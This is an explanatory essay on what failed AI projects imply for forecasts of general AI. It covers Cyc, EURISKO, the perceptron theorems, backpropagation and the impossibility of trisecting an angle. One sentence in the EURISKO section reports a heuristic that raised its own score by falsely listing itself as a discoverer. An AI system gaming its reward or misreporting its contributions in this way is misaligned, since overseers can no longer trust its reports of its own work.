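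Lighthill had complained that chess programs played only like experienced amateurs. McCarthy replied that he had bet £250 on their doing better by 1978, and would be disappointed but not extremely surprised to lose. He thought that master-level play would probably have to wait for an easy way to give programs general patterns of pieces, and he did not see how to set a date after which failure to solve this problem would make the field a disappointment. He lost the bet in 1978, when the Scottish master David Levy beat the strongest program of the time. Programs kept improving after that, so he was right not to treat the date as decisive, but he was wrong about what they needed, since faster search took them past master level without any general facility for patterns.

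McCarthy's point about dates is fair, and is much the same as the one Feyerabend made against Lakatos. But McCarthy didn't say, as he could have, how much each decade of failure would reduce the chance of success.

McCarthy's review also lists approaches that researchers had "explored and tentatively rejected", including random search and sequence extrapolation. Sequence extrapolation means predicting how a sequence continues, which is also the first stage in training a language model. McCarthy does not describe the programs, but they could not have been like today's language models, because nobody in the early 1970s had a large neural network, billions of words of digital text, or the computing power to combine them. He was right to call the rejection tentative, because "sequence extrapolation" is broad enough to include methods that nobody has thought of yet.

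### Why AM and EURISKO ran out of discoveries

Douglas Lenat made the longest attempt to overcome these obstacles by symbolic means. It began with his 1976 doctoral project, a mathematics program called AM (Automated Mathematician). AM started with 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, and about 250 heuristics. It kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by how worthwhile it looked, and always did the one with the highest score. When a concept had very few examples, one heuristic added the task of trying a slightly more general version. Many small steps of this kind led AM to the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. AM then stopped making discoveries and returned to elementary arithmetic, and eventually no task scored high enough to be worth doing.

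Lenat explained this by counting. Each interesting discovery had drawn on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic had contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so there were about as many discoveries as heuristics. AM couldn't invent new heuristics, and that ability would have been hard to add. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to a mathematical function in Lisp often gives another sensible function. But when Lenat made similar changes to heuristics, the result was nearly always useless.

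EURISKO, the next program, used a language designed to let it modify heuristics as well as concepts. It is famous for winning a 1981 tournament in which players designed fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships, while EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat, who had gone through the program's output every morning and deleted the heuristics he thought bad, gave himself 60% of the credit. One bad heuristic rose almost to the top score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

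EURISKO also ran out of discoveries, because its heuristics for inventing heuristics stopped producing anything new after a dozen or so uses. Lenat concluded that people keep making discoveries because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of common-sense knowledge. A doctor, for example, can get the idea of encircling an infection from the way a general encircles an army. Lenat thought a program would need a similar stock, and he saw no way to get it into a computer except by entering it by hand.

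Lenat's whole next project depended on this diagnosis, which was plausible but untested. People differ from EURISKO in many ways besides knowing more, and no experiment showed that common sense was the difference that mattered. Nobody else could examine AM or EURISKO, and it wasn't clear what had made AM work. In 1984 the researchers Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna pointed out that Lenat's thesis described some heuristics too vaguely for anyone to rebuild AM, and Lenat had not published the code. Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded in their reply that apparently simple parts of AM, such as its test for whether two concepts were similar, contained a lot of hidden knowledge about mathematics.

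### Cyc

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japanese competition. The plan had three stages. First, people would enter common-sense knowledge by hand in a formal language, which Lenat compared to priming a pump. Second, once the system had enough knowledge to understand ordinary text, it would learn by reading, with less and less help. Third, after catching up with human knowledge, it would go further by running its own experiments.

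In a 1985 paper, the Cyc team planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds, then 30,000 more by adapting those, all by 1993 and with about 150 person-years of work. The team soon decided that it needed to encode what encyclopedias leave out because their writers assume every reader knows it. One early exercise was the pair of sentences "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To follow them, a reader has to know something about death, war and time, and about why a general might mourn an enemy. Any gap in this knowledge could lead Cyc to a silly conclusion. For example, after it was given the fact that bronze is still bronze when it melts, Cyc inferred that a melted bronze statue is still a statue.

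Cyc stores its knowledge as assertions, such as "Socrates is a human" and "all humans are mortal", and programs derive further assertions from them. Many assertions hold only by default, so Cyc can infer that a bird flies until it is told that the bird is a penguin. Others hold only in a certain context, so Cyc can store both that Socrates is alive in 450 BC and that he is dead now without contradiction. These features made the language very expressive, but they also made general reasoning in it very slow. The team responded by writing more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs, each fast on one kind of problem, and kept a fully general one as a fallback. By 2007 they had found that Cyc ran faster with the general program switched off, and in 2010 they switched it off permanently. Lighthill had predicted a similar problem for general methods applied to a large body of knowledge.

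Dreyfus attacked Cyc in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, when the project was about halfway through its first ten years. One of his examples came from Lenat's writings: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." People know at once that "it" is the dog. Dreyfus thought they do so partly by imagining themselves in Mary's place, which takes feelings and a body as well as facts. He also argued that adding facts makes it harder for a program to find the relevant ones, whereas people find relevant information more easily as they learn more about a subject. In response, Lenat proposed adding knowledge about which facts to consider and when. Dreyfus replied that the program would then have to search through those facts too.

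The argument about bodies has held up poorly, since language models resolve sentences like the one about Mary without a body. The argument about relevance was better, and the slowness of Cyc's general reasoner supports it. Dreyfus was also more careful in his conclusion than in 1965. He called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme, in Lakatos's sense, and saw "no reason to think it could ever succeed", but he conceded that nobody had proved it impossible.

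### How Cyc's predictions turned out

In about 1990 Lenat reported that Cyc was on schedule to start learning by itself around 1995. *Scientific American* reported in 1991 that he thought this would require about 10 million facts. In 1995 Cyc had about a million assertions, entered in an improved language, and Lenat expected it to start learning by reading and discovery within the next ten years. In 2001 it had 1.5 million. Lenat hoped that volunteers on the internet would help raise the number to 100 million by 2007, which he thought was about as much as a typical person knows. He also hoped that by 2011 Cyc would have learned everything that people collectively know.

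None of this happened. Cycorp, the company Lenat had formed to continue the work, released part of the knowledge base to the public but withdrew it in 2017. In 2016 Lenat described Cyc as more or less done, apart from specialist knowledge for particular customers, and turned to selling it. Cyc had still not begun to learn by itself when he died in 2023. In *Cyc*, a history of the project, Liu puts the totals at 40 years, 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

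Most of the 30 million assertions must have been simple facts or have been added in bulk. The team once estimated that encoding and testing a single rule took about 80 minutes. At that speed, 30 million would have taken about 20,000 person-years, ten times what the project used. But a count of assertions can also understate what a system knows. For example, 10,000 named groups of animals form about 50 million pairs. A single rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one includes the other, covers every pair, so facts like "no mouse is a moose" don't have to be entered separately.

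Cyc's capabilities are hard to judge because Cycorp published no results on the public benchmarks that other researchers used. Cycorp may have had commercial secrets to protect, and the benchmarks may not have measured what its customers wanted. Still, a system with broad common sense should have been able to do well on at least some tests of common sense, and publishing the scores would have attracted money and staff. The lack of published results is therefore some evidence against Cyc, though weaker than a bad score would have been.

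Cyc did have practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic to let doctors ask in English for patients who had had a certain infection after a certain operation. Cyc was supposed to find suitable candidates for clinical studies and explain the reasoning behind each choice. Other rule-based systems, however, had been answering questions from databases and explaining their answers since the 1970s. Cycorp also supported itself for decades, which few AI companies of its generation managed. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the computer scientist Wolfram (2023) agreed wholeheartedly with Lenat that a useful AI must have a lot of knowledge of the world built in. This supports Lenat's view of the problem but leaves open whether hand-written logic was the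 way to solve it.

### What Cyc's failure rules out

Cyc is a better test than most failed projects, because Lenat predicted the outcome beforehand and said how likely it was. According to Dreyfus, he said in a television documentary that the project had a 60% chance of success. Suppose a forecaster reached 60% by giving a 75% chance that hand-entered knowledge could be enough, and an 80% chance that Cyc would succeed if so. Cyc's failure would lower the 75% to 38%. Another forecaster might have reached 60% by giving the idea only a 65% chance of being right, but Cyc a 92% chance of succeeding if it was. That forecaster would lower the 65% to 13%.

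Chess programs got better as computers got faster, so it was reasonable to blame slow computers for their early weakness. That excuse is weaker for Cyc, because computers became many thousands of times faster during its lifetime and the promised learning never started. It is also hard to argue that Cyc just needed more knowledge. Lenat had put the amount needed at about 10 million facts, and the project eventually went well past that. A supporter could answer that he later spoke of 100 million, or that the early count used a different language. But if supporters raise the threshold each time Cyc passes it, the claim that the next one will be enough becomes less credible.

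The evidence also has weaknesses. Cyc was a single project whose leader made most of the important decisions about how to represent knowledge, and outsiders could examine only parts of the result. Another team might have chosen a better language or organised the work differently. Cyc also depended on a false auxiliary assumption, that a system with enough common sense could turn English into logic. Cyc never did this well enough to learn from ordinary books, so nobody found out what a logical system could do after reading them.

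For a forecaster's purposes, the record does rule out reaching AGI by entering tens of millions of assertions by hand and waiting for the system to start learning. It doesn't prove that a billion assertions would also fail. But at Cyc's average cost of nearly seven dollars an assertion, entering a billion would cost almost seven billion dollars, and nothing in the project's history suggests that would be enough.

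The case against symbolic AI in general is weaker, because hand entry is only one way to obtain rules and facts. Much of the confidence in symbolic AI had come from the lack of an alternative. Newell and Simon, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, wrote that the main evidence for their hypothesis was "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence might work. The success of neural networks removed this reason for believing that intelligence *must* consist of manipulating symbols. That success is mainly evidence that another approach is more likely to reach AGI first, and it does not show that symbolic methods cannot reach it.

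Symbolic methods may also succeed as parts of hybrid systems. Lenat came to hope for this, and Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* describes the system he envisaged, which would combine Cyc with a large language model. The language model could read fluently, which Cyc never could, and Cyc could check the language model's conclusions. If such a system did learn from books, however, much of its success would be due to the language model.

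Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2, which the company described in 2025, combines a language model with a symbolic program. Many geometry problems become easy once somebody adds the right extra point or line to the diagram. The language model proposes these additions, and the symbolic program applies fixed rules of geometry to deduce everything that follows, until it reaches the required result or needs another suggestion. The system solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems it attempted from International Mathematical Olympiads between 2000 and 2024. In tests of its predecessor on 30 Olympiad problems, the symbolic program alone solved 14, and the combination solved 25.

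So the rules contributed a lot, and the network kept supplying new ideas when the rules ran out, much as Lenat had wanted common sense to do for EURISKO. Geometry suits this arrangement unusually well because a few rules cover the whole subject and a program can check every step. Even in geometry, though, the symbolic part was not essential. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, including the geometry problem, by writing their proofs in ordinary language.

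## Did the theorems on perceptrons rule out neural networks?

In the 1970s many AI researchers believed that mathematics had ruled out neural networks. The supposed proof was in *Perceptrons*, a book by two leading supporters of symbolic AI at MIT (Minsky and Papert, 1969). It showed that a simple kind of network could not do certain simple tasks, such as telling whether a drawing was all in one piece, unless some of the network's parts took input from a large share of the drawing. Nearly all of the theorems are sound. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, checks the mathematics and reports one faulty proof, of a result the book never uses again. But today's language models are neural networks, so either the theorems did not apply to neural networks in general or people misunderstood what they implied.

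### Rosenblatt's machine

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958, with money from the US Navy. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first machine, the Mark 1, which had a "retina" of 400 sensors in a 20 × 20 grid, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Fixed wiring connected each intermediate unit to at most 40 sensors. An output unit multiplied the signal from each intermediate unit by a weight, added up the results, and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. Training changed only these weights. If an output unit was off when it should have been on, the machine raised the weights of the active intermediate units. If it was on when it should have been off, the machine lowered them.

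Rosenblatt correctly claimed that this procedure would always find weights that gave the right answer for every training example, if such weights existed. To prove this, we can treat the list of weights as an arrow starting from zero, and suppose that some arrow of length 1 gives all the right answers with a margin of at least γ. Each correction moves the machine's weights at least γ in the direction of that solution, so n corrections move them at least nγ. But the machine makes a correction only after a mistake, which keeps the arrow's length from exceeding R√n, where R is the length of the largest input. So nγ is at most R√n, and the machine makes at most (R/γ)² corrections. The theorem doesn't apply when suitable weights don't exist.

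*The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The report followed a demonstration in which a computer simulation learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. Rosenblatt complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though he had made some large claims himself. His technical writing was more cautious. In 1962 he pointed out that a simple perceptron could not recognise a square in a new position unless that position overlapped the old one, and that perceptrons had made almost no progress in separating a figure from its background.

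### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert asked what such a machine could compute with the best possible weights, regardless of how those weights were found. They let each intermediate unit, or detector, compute any yes-or-no function of its input points. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, points out that this makes the machine more powerful than Rosenblatt's original.

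A detector that saw the whole picture could answer any question by itself, so the theory is about how much each detector has to see. The *order* of a yes-or-no question about a picture is the smallest number k for which some perceptron whose detectors each see at most k points can answer it correctly for every picture. "Are more than half of the points on?" has order 1, because the output unit can add up the points. Minsky and Papert thought a question suited perceptrons only if its order stayed below some fixed limit as the picture got larger.

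Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two points is on. Suppose that each detector sees one point, so that the output unit in effect receives the two points, with weights a and b and a threshold t. When both points are off, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so t must be at least 0. When only the first point is on, the answer should be yes, so a must be greater than t, and for the same reason b must be greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t. But when both points are on, the answer should be no, so a + b must be at most t. Therefore no choice of weights and threshold can satisfy all four conditions.

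A detector that takes both points as input removes the difficulty. If x and y are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the total x + y − 2xy is 1 when exactly one point is on and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or therefore has order 2.

Exclusive-or is also the smallest case of parity, the problem of telling whether an odd number of points are on. For n points, parity has order n, so at least one detector has to see every point. To prove this, suppose a perceptron computes parity with detectors that each see at most k points. We can replace any detector with a weighted sum of simpler ones, each of which sees no more points than the original and responds only when all of its points are on. The formula for exclusive-or is an example, since its term xy is 1 only when both points are on.

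Parity depends only on how many points are on, so a perceptron that computes parity still does so after its points are rearranged. The average of all the rearranged perceptrons also computes parity, because their totals for any input are all on the same side of the threshold, and so is the average of those totals. In the averaged perceptron, all detectors that see the same number of points have the same weight.

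Suppose t points are on. The number of two-point detectors that respond is the number of pairs among those points, t(t − 1)/2, and the number of three-point detectors that respond is the number of triples, t(t − 1)(t − 2)/6. In general, detectors connected to i points contribute a polynomial in t of degree i, so the machine's total is a polynomial of degree at most k. For the machine to compute parity, this total must be below the threshold when t is 0, above it when t is 1, below it when t is 2, and so on up to n. (If a total exactly equals the threshold, raising the threshold slightly removes the tie.) The polynomial therefore crosses the threshold at least n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k must be at least n. With three points, for example, the total must cross the threshold three times, but a parabola can cross it only twice.

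To compute parity, the Mark 1 would have needed a detector wired to all 400 sensors, ten times as many as it allowed per detector. The weights can also be a problem. With only the simpler detectors, the parity of three points can be written as x + y + z − 2(xy + xz + yz) + 4xyz, and the largest weight doubles with each point added. If the totals for "odd" and "even" must differ by at least 1, the largest weight for 400 points has at least 121 digits. Liu calculates that Rosenblatt's procedure would need at least 2ⁿ/n corrections to learn the parity of n points in this form, or about 27 billion for 40 points. The machine would eventually learn parity, by Rosenblatt's theorem, but the theorem gives no useful limit on how long that would take.

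The other famous result is about connectedness, or whether all the points that are on form a single figure. A perceptron can't determine this if each detector sees only a small area, which can be proved with exclusive-or alone. One proof uses three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end from the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If one link goes up and the other goes down, all three bars are connected. If both go the same way, one bar remains separate. No detector is wide enough to see both ends, so the total is the sum of a part that depends on the left link, a part that depends on the right link and a constant. As with exclusive-or, no weights can make this total high when the links differ and low when they match. Minsky and Papert gave a similar proof, using four figures that differ only at their ends.

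Detectors that take input from widely scattered points have the same problem. The construction in Liu's account fills every other row of a grid and puts scattered points in the rows between. The figure is connected only if each of those in-between rows has at least one point. If there are m such rows, each 4m² points wide, some detector has to cover at least m points. The order of connectedness therefore grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points in the picture. Minsky and Papert wrote that on a 100 × 100 grid with opposite edges joined, each detector would have to cover many hundreds of points.

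Some results were more favourable to perceptrons. With detectors that each depend on at most four points, a perceptron can calculate the number of separate pieces in a picture minus the number of holes. It can therefore tell whether a figure is in one piece, provided that none of the figures it is given have holes. But the perceptron compared poorly with an ordinary step-by-step program, which Minsky and Papert showed can decide connectedness for any figure while remembering only two positions in the picture.

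David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and readers can't tell at a glance which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of what people see at a glance, but not as a route to AGI. People can also count the dots or follow the pattern with a finger, and a machine that makes all its observations at once and then adds them up can't do anything like that.

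### What they judged about deeper networks

Researchers already knew how to get round the limits of a single trained layer. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example and noted that a network with several layers can compute any such function. But nobody had a reliable way to train the middle layers.

Minsky and Papert proved much less about multilayer networks. They pointed out that extra layers don't help if each unit takes input from only a few units in the layer below and the number of layers is fixed. With ten connections per unit, a unit three layers up depends on at most 1,000 points, however large the picture is. But if the connections are unrestricted, the network can compute anything, so there are no limits for a theory to describe, a problem they called "the monster of vacuous generality".

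Near the end of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert list the perceptron's attractions, including its simplicity and its learning theorem, and write that they see no reason to expect networks with more layers to share them. They call it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They add that perhaps somebody will discover "some powerful convergence theorem", meaning a guarantee like Rosenblatt's for networks with several layers.

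O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It was a bad misjudgment, but Minsky and Papert did not present it as a theorem, and they asked others to check it. Some evidence also supported it. Bernard Widrow, who led a neural network group at Stanford, told Olazaran that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general way to train more than one layer.

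Failures like Widrow's were better evidence against neural networks than the parity theorem was, because they involved the kind of machine that supporters wanted to build. But these failures were far from independent, because nearly all the early researchers used units that jump from off to on, which turned out to be a large part of the problem. A forecaster in 1969 who treated each group's failure as a separate test would have put too low a probability on neural networks working.

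### What the book did to the field

Many readers concluded that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) blames this on the culture of AI, in which researchers were looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence and so took any limit as a reason to reject the whole approach. He says that more than half of *Perceptrons* is about surprising things that perceptrons can do. He also retells the story as supporters of neural networks told it, with their field as Snow White and himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her, who brought back a pig's heart as false proof of her death.

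Papert admits, however, that there was "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and that part of the motive was to stop money and effort going into practical uses of neural networks that he thought were misguided. Minsky had been blunter in 1981, when neural networks were still out of favour, telling an interviewer that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

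The dates make it hard to believe that the book killed neural network research. Liu calls the killing an "alleged episode", and Olazaran's interviews show that two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks before the book came out. Widrow's group moved to signal processing around 1965, after its failures with multilayer networks. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its network, Minos, in 1966, then built a robot called Shakey using mainly symbolic methods. Only Rosenblatt carried on, working on a perceptron called Tobermory that was supposed to see, hear and speak, but his funding was shrinking. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Navy office that funded him, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

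The book's arguments may have helped drive away researchers who left before it was published. Minsky had published some of the arguments in 1961 and had debated Rosenblatt at conferences, and early researchers confirmed to Olazaran that the criticism had affected the field by the mid-1960s. The book itself could have done more harm by discouraging newcomers. Paul Werbos, then a graduate student at Harvard, says that in 1970 or 1971 he showed Minsky a way of training networks with several layers and that Minsky wasn't interested. Minsky told Olazaran that he remembered the idea and had thought it impractical, because it needed something like 100,000 repetitions and was likely to get stuck. Werbos applied the method to political forecasting in his 1974 thesis.

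Olazaran concludes more generally that people can always go on arguing about scientific evidence, and that a controversy ends when one side has gathered more allies and resources than the other can match. Symbolic AI's included the digital computer and the Defense Department's research agency, which paid for most of the field's work. This explains fairly well how people came to treat a theorem about one kind of perceptron as a verdict on every neural network, since the mathematics didn't require that step. It explains less well why neural networks did so badly in the 1960s, because Widrow had money, students and a good reputation and still couldn't train the middle layers.

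### Backpropagation

The difficulty was deciding which weights had caused a mistake. An output unit's value can be compared with the right answer, but there is no given right answer for a unit in a middle, or hidden, layer. Rosenblatt had suggested in 1962 that errors could be passed back from the output, and had used the term "back-propagating", but he had no theory of how well this would work. Units that jump from off to on made the problem worse, because a small change to a weight usually has no effect on such a unit, and so doesn't show whether the weight should be raised or lowered.

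David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method now called backpropagation in 1986. David Parker and Yann LeCun had each described something similar the year before, and Werbos had worked out essentially the same method in the 1970s. The first change was to use units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as their total input increases. A common choice of curve has the slope o(1 − o), where o is the unit's output, which makes it possible to calculate how much a small change in the input would affect the output.

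For each training example, the network calculates its output and then an error signal for each output unit. This signal is the unit's slope multiplied by the difference between the right answer and its output. If the output is 0.6 and should be 1, the signal is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.096. Working backwards, each hidden unit then multiplies the signal of each output unit it feeds by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by its own slope. If its output is 0.5 and the connection has a weight of 2, its signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.096, or 0.048. Finally, each weight changes in proportion to the signal of the unit it leads to and the output of the unit it comes from. Here the signals are positive, so the weights from active units go up. The backward calculation takes about as much computation as the forward one, and the same steps apply to a network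 with more layers.

Backpropagation makes small changes to the weights that reduce the error, and it can get stuck where no small change helps, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. It therefore did not provide the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had said somebody might find. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams admitted that the method could get stuck, but claimed that in practice it led to solutions "in virtually every case" and that they had therefore answered the challenge.

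A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of n points with n hidden units. The first hidden unit switches on if at least one point is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. Their connections to the output unit have weights that alternate between +1 and −1, and the output unit has a threshold of one half. If five points are on, the first five hidden units switch on, and the output unit's total input is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If six are on, the total is 0. When Rumelhart and his colleagues trained a network on the parity of four points, it learned a solution of this kind, in which the hidden units counted the points that were on.

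None of this contradicts the theorem, which requires at least one detector to be connected to every point, as every hidden unit in this network is. The network is a perceptron of order n in Minsky and Papert's sense, except that its detectors were learned, whereas those in Rosenblatt's machine were fixed. A deep enough network can also compute parity with units that each have only a few inputs. It can compute the exclusive-or of pairs of points, then of pairs of those results, and so on. For 400 points this takes nine rounds. The theorem about local connections and a fixed number of layers doesn't rule this out, because the number of layers grows with the number of points. Parity has since become a standard test case in theorems about transformers, which are another class of machine.

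So the theorems ruled out particular machines for particular tasks, and supporters of neural networks could accept them all and change the machine. Block made this point in 1970, when he wrote that perceptron researchers regarded the simple version as "a temporary handhold". But a network that can compute parity won't necessarily learn it. Parity over many points is still hard to learn from questions and answers alone, much as multiplication was for the small transformers in the first section.

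### Does success on small problems carry over to large ones?

Minsky and Papert did not accept that backpropagation had answered their criticism. In the 1988 expanded edition of their book, they wrote that it was only an efficient way to do hill-climbing, in which a program repeatedly makes whatever small change improves the result. In their experience, hill-climbing worked on easy problems but almost always became impractical on larger and more complex ones. They complained that "virtually nothing has been proved" about the range of problems on which backpropagation would work.

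Papert illustrated the point with a network that had learned exclusive-or. It needed 2,232 repetitions, or about 558 for each of the four possible inputs. He thought the examples in the literature were all so small that researchers could easily have run them in 1970, and that the new theories might therefore rest on "quicksand".

Minsky and Papert had a mathematical reason to worry that perceptrons that worked on small pictures would fail on large ones. Divide a picture into three equal regions, A, B and C. The question "Does A have more points turned on than C?" has order 1, and so does the same question about B and C. But the order of the combined question, whether A and B each have more points turned on than C, grows without limit as the picture gets larger. A perceptron might therefore answer each separate question easily, and even the combined one on a small picture, but fail at the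 combined one on a large picture. The theorem doesn't cover networks with trained hidden layers, but it shows how misleading a small demonstration can be.

They were right that the demonstrations of the 1980s didn't show that neural networks would work at a useful size. But Papert also said that networks "scale very badly", and this prediction has failed. In 2012 a network with about 60 million weights, trained by backpropagation on 1.2 million photographs, easily won a contest to sort pictures into a thousand categories. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights. A network for exclusive-or needs seven adjustable numbers, five weights and two thresholds, so GPT-3 was 25 billion times as large, and the basic method of training still worked. Researchers built large networks and found that they could learn before anyone had supplied the theoretical analysis that Papert thought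 was missing.

Minsky's interview with Olazaran suggests one reason he had expected otherwise. In the 1960s, he said, training "efficiently" meant a few thousand trials, whereas by the time of the interview a million was "not so bad". His judgement about multilayer networks had depended partly on an assumption about the cost of computing, and that cost kept falling.

In *Foreword, Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) says it is "the wrong question" to ask whether the book killed research on perceptrons. He would rather know what Minsky and Papert understood that was missing from neural network research in the 1960s and 1980s, and is probably missing from more recent work. One candidate is Papert's insistence on asking which tasks are hard for a machine, and why. Papert wanted a theory of tasks that would explain why exclusive-or took 2,232 repetitions. Large networks have succeeded at many tasks without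 such a theory, but it would still be useful when they fail. Bai and colleagues' explanation of why their network failed to learn multiplication is a small part of such a theory.

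## Why is it hard to prove that an unbuilt system cannot work?

Minsky and Papert could prove theorems about the perceptron because they had defined it exactly, but they could only guess about deeper networks that nobody yet knew how to train. Most claims that an approach cannot reach AGI are likewise about machines that don't exist yet. One working machine would disprove such a claim, but proving it requires showing that every machine the approach could produce will fail. Nobody can list those machines, because the details of an approach keep changing.

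Suppose a forecaster gives an approach a 50% chance of working. The forecaster also thinks that, if it does work, there is a 60% chance that a version people have already thought of will succeed and a 40% chance that only a new one will. If a critic then proves that every known version fails, the probability that the approach works falls only to 0.2/0.7, or 29%. For it to fall below 5%, the forecaster would have to have been about 95% sure beforehand that a working version, if there was one, would be among the known ones.

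### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford made a general argument of this kind in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they can think of, but Stanford argues that their lists of rivals have usually been incomplete. The observations that supported Newton's theory of gravity in the eighteenth century also fit Einstein's, which nobody had thought of yet. He infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking theories that fit the evidence as well as the ones they accept. In a passage quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, he blames human minds, which are "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious possibilities.

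A critic who says that an approach must fail because every way of making it work fails is assuming that the list of ways is complete. The list may be missing designs that nobody has thought of. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and although he was writing about theories, the same reasoning applies to designs. Supporters make a similar assumption about obstacles when they defend their approach by saying that nobody has found one it can't get round.

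Several philosophers think Stanford claims too much. Ruhmkorff denies that the historical evidence is enough to show that today's theories probably have plausible rivals nobody has thought of. According to Sample's *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, other critics think past scientists missed alternatives because of the circumstances of their time. For example, nobody in the eighteenth century had the geometry Einstein used, so their failure to think of his theory may reveal little about scientists now.

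Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that how likely scientists are to have overlooked a rival to a theory depends on how their community is organised and how long the theory has been around. The same applies to AI. As with failed projects, a fruitless search for a working version of an approach is strong evidence against it only if the search had a good chance of finding one. The number of researchers can be a poor guide to that chance, because a thousand laboratories that copy one another's methods may search little more widely than one.

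Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists miss alternatives to their theories but thinks that parts of those theories can still be trustworthy. J. J. Thomson, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but they all believed that it had a negative charge. Stanford objects that people can't tell which parts will survive until the theory has changed. Chakravartty replies that scientists can identify some of them beforehand, because they understand certain properties well enough to use them to manipulate other things, as experimenters do with charge.

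A critic of an AI approach can similarly object to a feature that every version of the approach must share. Such an objection also applies to versions nobody has thought of yet, whereas an objection to a detail stops applying once somebody changes that detail. But the critic has to specify the shared feature before the next version appears.

### Trisecting an angle

Mathematicians have proved this kind of impossibility for an old problem in geometry. The ancient Greeks could divide any angle into two equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but they couldn't find a way to divide every angle into three equal parts. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. He didn't need to examine every possible construction, because they all combine the same few kinds of steps.

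An angle of 60° is easy to construct. Trisecting it would give an angle of 20°, and from that a length equal to cos 20°. For any angle θ, cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ. If θ is 20° and x stands for 2cos 20°, this becomes

x³ − 3x − 1 = 0,

because cos 60° is ½. Anyone who could trisect 60° could therefore construct a root of this equation, starting from a length of 1.

Each step of a compass-and-straightedge construction finds where two lines, two circles, or a line and a circle cross, which requires solving at most a quadratic equation. A construction can therefore produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots.

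Now suppose that a root of the equation can be calculated using only arithmetic and square roots. If there is more than one such root, we choose the one that needs the fewest square roots. We can write it as a + b√w, where √w is the last square root in the calculation and a, b and w need only the earlier ones. Then a − b√w is also a root, for the same reason that the two solutions of a quadratic equation differ only in the sign before the square root. The equation has no x² term, so its three roots add up to zero and the third root is −2a. But −2a needs fewer square roots than the root we chose, which is a contradiction.

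The only remaining possibility is a root that needs no square roots, which would have to be a whole number or a fraction. If it is p/q in lowest terms, then p³ − 3pq² − q³ = 0, so p divides q³ and q divides p³. Since p and q share no factors, each must be 1 or −1, and x must be 1 or −1. But x³ − 3x − 1 is −3 when x is 1, and 1 when x is −1, so neither is a root. Therefore no construction can trisect 60°, however many steps it has.

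The theorem is narrower than it sounds. Some angles, such as 90°, are easy to trisect. Repeated halving can also approximate a third of any angle as closely as desired, because ⅓ = ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on. For 60°, the first ten terms give an error of about a fifty-thousandth of a degree.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a ruler with two marks on it, which can trisect any angle by a method attributed to Archimedes. Draw a circle centered on the corner of the angle, O, with a radius equal to the distance between the marks. The sides of the angle cross the circle at A and B. Extend AO past O. Then slide the ruler until it passes through B with one mark on the circle, at C, and the other on the extension outside the circle, at D. The angle at D is exactly a third of the original angle.

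To see why, let δ be the angle at D. CD and CO are equal, so triangle DCO also has an angle of δ at O. Angle OCB is an exterior angle of that triangle, so it is 2δ. OC and OB are equal, so the angle at B is 2δ too. The original angle AOB is an exterior angle of triangle DOB, so it is δ + 2δ = 3δ.

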